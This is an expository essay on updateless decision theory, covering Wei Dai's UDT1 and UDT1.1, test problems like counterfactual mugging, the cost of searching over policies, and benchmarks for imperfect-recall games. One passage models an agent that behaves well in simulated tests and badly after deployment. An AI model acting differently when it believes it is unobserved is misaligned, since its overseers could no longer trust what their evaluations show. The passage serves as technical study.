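# Updateless decision theory and the problem of turning it into a working program

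## What updateless choice is, and what a program would need

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Most versions recommend maximising expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the highest total. The versions disagree about which probabilities to use.

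*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) informally describes causal decision theory (CDT) as favouring acts that cause good outcomes, and evidential decision theory (EDT) as favouring acts that indicate them. A CDT agent holds fixed whatever its act cannot influence, above all the past, and picks the act that brings about the best results. An EDT agent also treats its act as evidence about the world, so it considers how good things probably are given each act and picks the act for which they are best.

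Both theories are updateful, meaning that the agent first updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then picks the best action according to the updated beliefs. Updateless decision theory (UDT) skips the update. Wei Dai (2009) introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A UDT agent compares policies, which are complete mappings from possible observations to actions. It calculates each policy's expected utility under its prior, the beliefs it held before making the observations. It then takes the action that the best policy assigns to its actual observation.

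An updateless agent uses an observation to select an action from its policy, but it still considers the branches that the observation has ruled out when it evaluates policies. In everyday choices, this leads to the same action as updating on the observation. "Take an umbrella if it rains" is the best policy, and it is also what someone would decide after looking out of the window and seeing rain. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, grant that conditioning on observations is usually the best policy. The two methods can recommend different actions when the world contains a predictor, which is anything whose behaviour depends on what the agent does or would do.

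### Counterfactual mugging

The case that separates them most cleanly comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. On heads, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on tails. Omega explains all this and adds that the coin has landed tails. Should the agent pay? (Nesov's own sums were $100 and $10,000, which changes nothing.)

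Seen from after the toss, paying looks absurd. The $100 belonged to a branch that did not happen, Omega will never come back, and the agent would simply be $10 poorer. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Before the toss the sum comes out differently:

- Policy of paying on tails: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45.
- Policy of refusing on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0.

The updateless agent pays because the policy of paying has an expected value of $45 under its prior, and the coin landing tails does not change that figure. Before the toss, an updateful agent would have agreed with this calculation and signed a contract binding itself to pay, but in Nesov's story it first hears of the game after the toss. The standard version also stipulates that the agent does not suspect it might be the simulation inside Omega's prediction. If it did, paying could cause the $100 to arrive, and even a CDT agent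 might pay.

### Four more test problems

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the oldest of the set. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put in the million if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box. The CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the boxes and taking both always yields $1,000 more. The EDT agent and the updateless agent take only the opaque box, because one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The problem tests whether the agent treats the prediction as depending on its choice. It does not test updatelessness as such, because the agent observes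 nothing relevant before it chooses.

In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000. Suppose the agent sees the million. Because the choice no longer gives any evidence about the contents, EDT now agrees with CDT and recommends taking both boxes. The updateless agent leaves the $1,000. Its best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the second box is full and take it if the second box is empty. With a 99% reliable predictor, that policy has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, attribute the difference to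 the fact that CDT and EDT condition on what the agent has observed. This removes from the calculation the link from the agent's policy through the prediction to the money.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she believes its promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT agents would refuse. Because they can foresee this, they cannot promise sincerely, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000 and the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, a policy of paying loses $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing loses $990,000, so the updateless agent pays. Many people agree with it here but still want to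 take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life.

EDT makes the opposite mistake in XOR blackmail. In the version on the LessWrong page *termite dilemma*, an honest predictor sends a landlord a letter stating that exactly one of two things is true. Either the landlord will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to deal with. The EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, even though it has no effect on whether there are any. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the prediction is perfect. A landlord with a policy of paying receives the letter whenever there are no termites, and so loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on top of the expected termite bill of $10,000. A landlord who refuses pays only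 the termite bill. The updateless and CDT agents both refuse. In an earlier form, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, a stock-trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a $150 million loss and a demand for $100 million. If the program follows EDT, the sender collects in 99.6% of cases.

XOR blackmail rules out agents that pass the other tests by treating every correlation with their own choice as a form of control. Such an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it also pays the blackmailer, because paying is evidence that its house has no termites.

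### Why anyone would want such an agent

The main argument is about stability. Soares and Fallenstein, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI, imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code. The agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent stays as it is, both will defect. Under CDT, the agent should therefore rewrite itself before the copying so that both will cooperate. After the copying, CDT no longer supports this change, even though the agent's goals are the same, because the agent now regards the other copy's choice as causally separate from its own.

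Soares and Fallenstein argue that the rewriting does not repair the fault, and that even a clever CDT agent could not be left to find the right rule for itself. The agent would rewrite itself to do well against predictions made after the rewrite, but it would still give in to anyone who had obtained its original code before the rewrite. In their example, a blackmailer has that code and is deciding whether to strike. The agent could make itself immune but declines, because it reasons that nothing it does now can causally affect what the old code will lead the blackmailer to expect.

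EDT has a related problem with information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent in the transparent Newcomb problem would pay for a blindfold, because it knows that seeing the full box would change its choice. An agent that already acts as it would have bound itself to act doesn't need blindfolds or contracts. The further claim that updateless agents able to change their own code would keep their decision rule needs a proof.

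### Whether updateless acts are rational

Many philosophers accept all the calculations above but reject the conclusion. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. MIRI's blog announcement *New paper* (2017) presents FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory. Schwarz's reply starts from the old idea that the best disposition to have may not produce the rational act. Suppose that a blackmailer could ruin you and asks for one dollar, with no chance of a repeat. A disposition to refuse would probably have kept the blackmailer away. But the blackmailer has not been deterred, and Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

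Updateless agents end up richer, but Schwarz answers that this depends on how one counts. Among agents already facing the full transparent box, those who take both boxes do better, by exactly $1,000. Updateless agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent faces a full box. Schwarz allows that an engineer designing an agent would want to count this way, but adds that the engineer has other options, such as building a CDT agent with enough pride to hate giving in to blackmailers. A world could also contain someone who punishes users of FDT in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that case unfair, since it penalises a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision.

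The older literature contains a similar dispute. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting that defence. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus, and criticises authors for often claiming that one theory performs better without defining performance.

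That complaint applies here. If performance means expected utility under the prior, the best policy wins by definition, and the arithmetic doesn't settle what someone in front of a full box has reason to do. An engineer can still ask whether anyone could build an agent that chooses this way, which Schwarz concedes is a sensible question.

### What the definition leaves out

The updateless rule cannot be implemented as a program as it stands, because it presupposes a prior, a way to tell what depends on the agent's own output, a feasible search over policies, and a way to learn. Wei Dai's two specifications, UDT1 and UDT1.1, make the rule more precise but supply none of these in general.

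The prior matters more for an updateless agent than for an updateful one, because evidence never reduces its influence. A reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who pays people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega pays $100, as Omega does, and the agent may meet either of them. Then paying Omega is the better policy only if the prior probability of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31%. The design therefore has to specify the agent's starting beliefs. In Dai's design, the programmer supplies them as a list of world programs (programs that represent the environment and contain or predict the agent), together with preferences about how each should run.

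Next, the agent must know what depends on its output. A deterministic program has exactly one output for a given input, but to compare paying with refusing, it has to work out what would follow from each, including the one it never does. A claim about what would follow from that other output is a logical counterfactual. Ordinary conditional probability cannot supply one if the agent is certain that it will pay. Refusing then has probability zero, and the formula for expected utility given refusal divides zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. Logic alone does not solve the problem either. Schwarz observes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent that supposes it gives an output that it does not give could derive both that the box is full and that it is empty.

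The agent must also recognise when code that looks nothing like its own is predicting it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, that both return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. A person sees at once that the answers must match. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would produce such judgements, and called handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

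The search over policies is easier to describe, but it also takes too much computation. For example, an agent that receives one bit and then makes one yes-or-no choice, ten times in a row, can face 2,046 different histories of bits. It therefore has 2^2046 policies, a number with 616 digits. Dai described a brute-force search for simplicity but expected a real system to use a cleverer method.

Learning is the subtlest gap, because an updateless agent can behave as though it learns. In Dai's example, an agent must predict each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy maps every history of draws to the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same prediction an updating agent would make. This works only if the agent's prior already contains the possibilities and the agent can work out the policy. Real agents meet neither condition. As Demski and Garrabrant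 stress, an agent inside its world is smaller than that world and cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. It also has logical uncertainty, meaning it is unsure of facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet computed. It is unclear whether the agent should treat the results of its own calculations as observations and decline to update on them too. If it always declines, it gets no benefit from thinking, but if it always updates, it gives up part of what made it updateless. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem, which they call logical updatelessness.

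An executable agent is a program that returns an action within finite time and memory and calls no unspecified or uncomputable routine. Dai's 2009 design does not qualify because its intuition subroutine is unspecified. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, weighs all computable environments and does not qualify either, because it is uncomputable. An executable program can still be impractical. A program that tries all the policies in the ten-bit example would eventually halt, but no computer that anyone could build would last long enough to finish running it.

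For a single test problem, however, a practical, executable agent takes only a few lines of code. A programmer specifies the coin, the payoffs and the fact that Omega's prediction matches the agent's answer, and the program compares $45 with $0. But the programmer has already done nearly all the hard work by hand, and the program runs into difficulty when it has to act in a world that nobody has described for it.

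## Wei Dai's two specifications, UDT1 and UDT1.1

Dai wanted a rule for an agent that has to work out for itself how the world responds to each answer it might give.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y. Answering "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

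Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string Z. The most direct consequences are for programs that call S as a subroutine. Any program that runs S on X receives Y, and someone who knows the program's code can trace what it does next. Other programs never call S but call a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or the first bit of that output. The choice of Y also determines what those subroutines return. Omega's prediction in counterfactual mugging is an example of this second kind of consequence, because Omega receives nothing from the agent but their calculations have matching results.

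Dai connects computations to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that contains S. Because the programmer may not know which program that is, the programmer gives the agent a list of programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function. An execution history is a complete record of how a program runs, and the utility function scores combinations of histories, one from each program. If what the programmer wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, this simplifies to a probability for each program and a separate utility for each program's history. Those probabilities are the agent's prior, which Dai presents as part of its preferences. Dai leaves open how to turn what people want from the physical world into preferences about programs.

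McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the design into compact notation. For an input X and a possible output Y:

```
EU_X(Y) = Σ_E  M(X, Y, E) · U(E)
```

Here E is a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is the utility of that list. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. A UDT1 agent calculates the expected utility of each output it could return, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

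The formula never conditions on having seen X. The input only identifies which call to S the output would answer. Suppose each program has its own utility, and one of them, P7, never runs S on X and contains nothing that depends on what S would do there. P7 runs the same way whatever Y is, so it adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect which is highest. The agent can ignore P7, as an updating agent would after ruling it out, but it never sets P7's probability to zero or rescales the others. If P7 instead contained a predictor that works out what S would do on X, the agent would have to keep it in the calculation.

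### The subroutine that nobody wrote

M is the "mathematical intuition subroutine". The world programs are deterministic, so M's probabilities express logical uncertainty. Dai specified M's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs. McAllister points out that the formalism also doesn't specify how much of the world programs' code M can read. Dai called the use of expected utility here a placeholder, since nobody had shown that it is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

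A great deal depends on this missing piece. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short Python program. With payments of $10 and $100, and with Omega asking for money on tails, it amounts to this:

```python
def world(coin):
    if coin == "tails":
        return -10 if S("tails") == "pay" else 0
    return 100 if omega_predict(S, "tails") == "pay" else 0
```

The agent maximises half of `world("tails")` plus half of `world("heads")`. The tails branch is easy to evaluate because paying costs $10. For the heads branch, M has to analyse `omega_predict`, whose code Dai left out, and estimate how its result depends on the agent's answer. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent would pay, and r the probability that it predicts payment if the agent would refuse.

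- Paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 × q.
- Refusing is worth ½ × $100 × r.

The agent therefore pays if q is more than ten percentage points higher than r. With the sums Dai used, $100 and $10,000, the threshold is one percentage point. If M fails to capture the connection and makes q and r equal, the UDT1 agent refuses, as a CDT agent would.

By writing a suitable M, a programmer could make a UDT1 agent take any available action in any problem, sensible or not. The formula specifies how the agent uses M's judgements about consequences, and good UDT1 agents differ from bad ones almost entirely in those judgements.

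Dai did have a preferred direction for filling the gap. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares as saying that Dai hoped to get M by conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution. The agent would treat "my code returns Y on input X" as a mathematical sentence that might be true or false, and ask how probable each history is if it is true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write UDT1 in this form:

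```
π*(o) = argmax_a  E_p( u | π*(o) = a )
```

Here π* is the agent's policy, o is its observation, a is an action, u is utility and p is the prior. As long as the agent does not already know its own policy, it sees the condition as neither a contradiction nor a tautology. This gives M a definite form, but it still needs a p that covers mathematical facts, and the division by zero returns for any action the agent is certain it won't take. Other researchers replaced M with a search for formal proofs.

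### The flaw Dai found in 2010

UDT1 picks one output for one input. Dai had assumed that an agent that picked well for each input would end up with the best overall policy. Some of the 2009 material already considered whole policies. For the urn problem, Dai suggested generating random functions from histories to predictions and looking for one with a high average score. A comment under the post proposed imagining that the agent's creator had time to write a giant lookup table with the best output for every input, and having the agent return the entry for X.

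In February 2010, Dai published a case in which choosing outputs one at a time fails. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

A UDT1 agent that sees "1" has to judge what its answer implies about S's output on "2". If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth $10. The agent is then indifferent and might as well take A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also takes A, so neither gets any money.

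Some UDT1 agents win this game. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the other copy choosing B when the input is 1, and probability 1 to the other copy choosing A when the input is 2. The copy that receives 1 then chooses A, the copy that receives 2 chooses B, and both predictions are correct. An M with the predictions swapped would be equally accurate, and UDT1 gives no reason to prefer either version. A programmer who installs one of them has coordinated the copies by hand, whereas M should be a general procedure that nobody adjusts for a particular game.

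Demski and colleagues describe a version with one clearly best outcome. An agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mismatch. It knows these rules on both turns.

Suppose that on one turn the agent believes its other instance will press red with probability p, whatever the agent itself does. Pressing red is then worth $5 × p, and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − p), so red is better when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. If the agent has the same expectation on both turns, it presses red twice and collects $5. It correctly predicted that its other instance would press red, so experience gives it no reason to revise that expectation.

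Building in the assumption that all instances act alike would solve the button case, because pressing green would then imply that green is pressed twice. But in Dai's game it would make both options look worthless. Assuming instead that the instances always differ doesn't help with either game.

The problem arises because the two instances see different things, and it doesn't require copies or amnesia. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the opposite result answers differently. UDT1 can ask for $10 if, again, it assigns more than a 2/3 chance to the simulation doing the same. As Demski and colleagues note, if the two turns at the buttons looked identical, one output would determine both choices and UDT1 would choose green every time.

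The flaw went unnoticed at first partly because the usual test problems do not expose it. With a good M, UDT1 correctly solves Newcomb's problem, its transparent version, Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, because in each of them the best response to one observation does not depend on how the agent would respond to another.

### UDT1.1 as a short program

Dai's correction was to put the input aside at first and choose a whole policy. In McAllister's notation, with f standing for a policy:

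```
f* = argmax_f  Σ_E  M(f, E) · U(E)
output = f*(X)
```

M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented f. Because the choice of f* doesn't depend on the input, the agent can compute f* once, store it, and look up its answer to each input.

In Dai's game there are four policies: A for both copies, B for both, A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. The last two are equally good. Both copies run the same code and break ties in the same way, so they choose the same policy, and each gets $10. With the buttons, green twice is worth $10, red twice is worth $5 and one of each is worth nothing, so UDT1.1 presses green. M no longer has to predict the other instance's answer, because f already specifies it.

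This works when all the instances share the same code and preferences. Two agents with different code and goals still have to reach an outcome that suits them both, and Dai took the 2010 example as a sign that logical correlation alone may never guarantee a fair outcome.

M still has no code behind it. For a small problem, though, a programmer can avoid needing M by handing over the world as a function of the agent's policy. Counterfactual mugging then takes about ten lines:

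```python
def world(policy, coin):
    pays = policy["tails"] == "pay"
    if coin == "tails":
        return -10 if pays else 0
    return 100 if pays else 0        # Omega's prediction

def udt11(observation):
    policies = [{"heads": h, "tails": t}
                for h in ("refuse", "pay") for t in ("refuse", "pay")]
    value = lambda p: 0.5 * world(p, "heads") + 0.5 * world(p, "tails")
    return max(policies, key=value)[observation]
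```

The program compares four policies. The two that pay on tails are each worth $45, and the other two are worth nothing. The policies tie in pairs because Omega asks for no money on heads. Given "tails", the program returns "pay". With a suitable `world` function and new lists of observations and actions, the same search gives the updateless answers to the other four test problems.

*Implementing Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, describes a more ambitious version, a Python project with an XML language for writing out decision problems, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. The code runs CDT, EDT and UDT on these problems and logs each calculation. A person still has to write each problem in XML before the agent can start.

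### What the policy parameter hides

Dai's `world` function calls S in one place and passes S to `omega_predict` in another. The ten-line program replaces both with `policy["tails"]`, so the programmer has already done the work that Dai left to M.

If `world` called `udt11` where it now reads from `policy`, running `world` would start `udt11`, which would run `world` again, and the program would never finish. An agent that is part of its world therefore cannot compare its options just by running the world. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game, who can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. An argmax requires a function of that kind, which an agent inside its environment doesn't have because its action is just another fact about the environment.

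The substitution also presupposes that someone has found every place where the agent's algorithm matters, including code that looks nothing like the agent's own. Even finding every exact copy would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The two are equal when the chance of a match is 75%, so an agent that estimated it at 70% would defect. The programmer can write "80%" into the world function in this example, but Dai's agent would have to derive the figure from the opponent's code.

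Sometimes it is unclear whether a part of the world should depend on the policy. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. A poster called AlephNeil discussed it in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). The problem appears to have the same structure as Newcomb's, with the lesion in place of the prediction. If the programmer lets the lesion depend on `policy`, the agent abstains, and if not, it smokes. AlephNeil argued that it should smoke, because Newcomb's predictor reads the agent's code without altering it, whereas the lesion would have to have determined part of the code, and UDT assumes that the designer chooses the code. One commenter who liked the rest of the post thought this looked like cheating. The ten-line program cannot settle the matter, because the answer is already in the `world`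 function it receives.

More broadly, AlephNeil thought that UDT is extremely simple and can be explained without logical uncertainty. That is true once someone has drawn the problem as a tree and marked the predictors as following the player's strategy, but it leaves open how an agent could draw the tree.

The parameter describes only the agent's answers. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat and for which some choices take more computation than others, but a table of observations and actions does not record the computation used to produce it. They also take the sets of possible observations and actions as given, and set aside how to identify them.

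### Counting the policies

Suppose now that a programmer has solved all of this and supplied the world as a function. UDT1.1 still has to find the best policy. Take an agent that chooses between two actions, sees one of two observations, chooses again, and so on. Over three steps it can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, counting the empty one at the start. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 histories and 2^1023 policies, which is about 9 × 10^307. (The earlier ten-bit example had 2,046 histories because the agent received a bit before its first choice.)

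The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. A computer that checked a billion policies a second would finish the five-step problem in about two seconds and the six-step problem in about 290 years. *Implementing Decision Theory* estimates that its project's running time also grows roughly doubly exponentially, and adds that minimising it was not a goal. If the programmer cannot limit the length of the agent's inputs, there are infinitely many policies and the search never ends.

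Ordinary planning avoids this explosion by working backwards. An agent that remembers its past and faces no predictors can start at the last step, find the better action at each history, and use those results to choose at the step before. Over ten steps, that takes 2,046 evaluations, two for each history. With predictors, this method fails because the value of an action at one history can depend on what the agent would do at another, including one it never reaches.

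No search method avoids this problem in every case. An environment could predict the agent's whole policy and give a score of 1 if it matches one particular policy among the 2^1023, and 0 otherwise. A policy that differs from the winning one at a single history scores the same as one that differs everywhere, so near misses don't help guide the search. An agent that learns about this environment only by testing policies may have to test nearly all of them. Reading the environment's code would help if the code stated the winning policy openly, but it could store only a scrambled version to check against, as websites do with passwords.

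Nobody expects to meet such a world, and an agent that did badly in it would be no worse for most purposes. But the example shows that a shorter search has to rely on some assumption about the world, which is why the later design UDT1.01 restricts the class of environments. A shorter description of the problem needs such an assumption too, because an arbitrary environment of this kind could assign a different payoff to every policy, and a table of those payoffs would need about 9 × 10^307 entries for the ten-step case. UDT1.1 takes all of that information as given, so it never has to learn any of it.

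UDT1 doesn't search over policies. It compares two actions each time an input arrives, so a ten-step run takes only ten comparisons. But it relies on M to estimate what it would do at the other histories, which caused the coordination flaw. Demski and colleagues still find UDT1 the more promising starting point. They argue that nobody can build a powerful agent by fixing its response to every situation in one enormous calculation, and that a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

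## Games written out in full and agents trained by reward

Someone has to give UDT1.1 a description of the world as a function of its policy. Game theorists have long used the game tree as a standard format for such descriptions. At some nodes chance picks the branch with fixed probabilities, at others the player picks an action, and every path ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of the player's nodes that look the same to the player. A strategy gives each action a probability at each information set, so it is a policy that may randomise, with the information sets as its observations.

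The game tree represents a predictor by including extra copies of the agent's decision. In counterfactual mugging, the real agent answers Omega on the tails branch, and a simulation of the agent answers on the heads branch. Both nodes belong to one information set, so the agent pays with the same probability, x, at both. The expected payoff is ½ × (−$10x) + ½ × $100x = $45x, which is highest when x is 1. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated choice comes before the real one on the same path, and the agent cannot tell them apart.

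Game theorists call a player absent-minded if it can pass through the same information set twice without knowing it. This is one form of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something it once knew or did. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains why designers of AI systems should care about such games. A system may have to delete private data after using it, for instance, or someone may test it in simulations that it can't distinguish from reality.

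### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997). A driver will pass two motorway exits that look identical, and on reaching one cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. A driver who always exits gets 0 and one who always continues gets 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit gets, on average:

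```
U(p) = (1 − p)·0 + p(1 − p)·4 + p²·1 = 4p − 3p²
```

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the average payoff is 4/3.

This is the UDT1.1 answer. The driver has one possible observation, "an exit", and the best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff before the trip starts, so the driver never has to work out which exit this is. The earlier UDT1.1 program would not find this policy, because it compares only deterministic policies, the best of which is worth 1. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, which is to let the agent observe a source of randomness before it decides. If the driver rolls a three-sided die at each exit, there are eight deterministic policies, and the three that continue on exactly two of the faces are each worth 4/3.

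Updating at the exit can spoil this plan. Suppose the driver intends to continue with probability 2/3. Every trip reaches the first exit and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so the driver estimates a 3/5 chance of being at the first. The driver then picks a new p to use at every exit by maximising 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p). This gives p = 1/3, which earns an average of only 1 per trip. The calculation gives the second exit too much weight because it counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, and also assumes that the new p applies at both.

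Tewolde and colleagues study two ways of reasoning that avoid this double counting. One keeps the 3/5 estimate but follows CDT, so the driver assumes that only the present choice will change. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. The other follows EDT, so the driver assumes that the same choice applies at both exits, but it assigns probabilities to whole trips rather than to individual visits to an exit. This gives the original formula again, and so p = 2/3.

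The best plan always passes both tests, but bad plans can pass them too. Consider a longer road on which the first two exits pay 0, the third pays 10 and driving past all three pays 1. A driver who always takes the first exit passes the CDT test, because continuing once leads to the second exit, which also pays 0. Continuing with probability 20/27 at each exit would earn about 1.83 on average. In the earlier game with the red and green buttons, pressing red twice passes the EDT test as well, because red is the best choice on each turn given red on the other. Dai found this flaw in UDT1.

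### How hard it is to find the best plan

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a computer can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree if the player has perfect recall. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Tewolde and colleagues found that it stays NP-hard even for trees three moves deep with a single information set, and, without absent-mindedness, for trees four moves deep with two actions per information set. Approximating the answer is also hard, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

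As in the driver's formula, the expected payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, and any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected payoff of some game. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

These results measure time against the size of the tree, which can be enormous. The ten-step problem with 2^1023 policies has only about half a million paths if it contains no predictors, so it fits easily in a computer's memory. A predictor that simulates one of the agent's answers adds one more choice to a path. A predictor that consulted the agent's answers to all 1,023 histories would add over a thousand choices to a path, making the tree too large to write out.

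For trees that do fit, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 61 problems with up to 23 million nodes. Some are random trees. In others, an agent searches a network for members of hidden groups but must forget every non-member it has checked. In a third kind, the agent goes through simulated tests before deployment.

Their simplest testing problem shows how an optimiser can get stuck at a local optimum. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well, but behaving badly in a test ends the game with 0. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs a second with the same probability. If the agent behaves well with probability x each time, its expected payoff is (0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²) × (10 − 9x). The best x is about 0.55, which gives 2.43. Always behaving badly gives only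 2, but a program that uses gradient ascent and starts below about x = 0.02 will end there.

The benchmark compares Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best strategy if it finishes, with several methods that reach only a local optimum. One of these is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the strategy a small step in the direction that improves it fastest. Another is RM+, a variant of regret matching. For each action at each information set, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mix of actions, and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. It then chooses actions in proportion to their totals. Neither method lists policies, and each step of either method takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

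| Problem | Nodes | Gurobi | Gradient descent | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group search | 1,800 | 2 min 40 s | 0.06 s | 0.03 s |
| Simulated tests | 13,000 | 4 min 21 s | 0.69 s | 1.01 s |
| Simulated tests | 4 million | no strategy in 4 h | 45 min 5 s | 7 min 3 s |
| Random tree | 23 million | no strategy in 4 h | 3 h 37 min | 23 min 5 s |

Each run used a single processor thread. Gurobi finished about 28% of the 61 problems, and none of those had more than about 100,000 nodes. On the two smaller problems in the table, all three methods found equally good strategies.

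On larger problems, the faster methods sometimes find worse strategies than Gurobi does. On a random tree of 24,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time, but its best strategy by then was worth 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the best from the other methods. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which climbing methods usually do very badly. In one of these problems, about 79% of random starting points lead to a payoff of 0.1, although 8.1 is possible.

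An ordinary computer can compute an updateless policy for problems of this size. The policy is usually good and sometimes provably the best, but the programmer still has to supply the whole game tree.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by playing many episodes and receiving rewards, without anyone writing out the game tree. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, considers a version in which the environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done, as Omega does.

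Suppose the agent is a neural network that, when told "tails", pays $10 with probability x. Each episode starts with a coin toss. On heads, Omega runs the current network on the input "tails" and pays $100 if it answers "pay". The average reward per episode is therefore $45x. A trainer could try a slightly higher and a slightly lower x for many episodes each and keep whichever earned more. This method compares the returns of whole policies, so it pushes x towards 1 and the network learns to pay.

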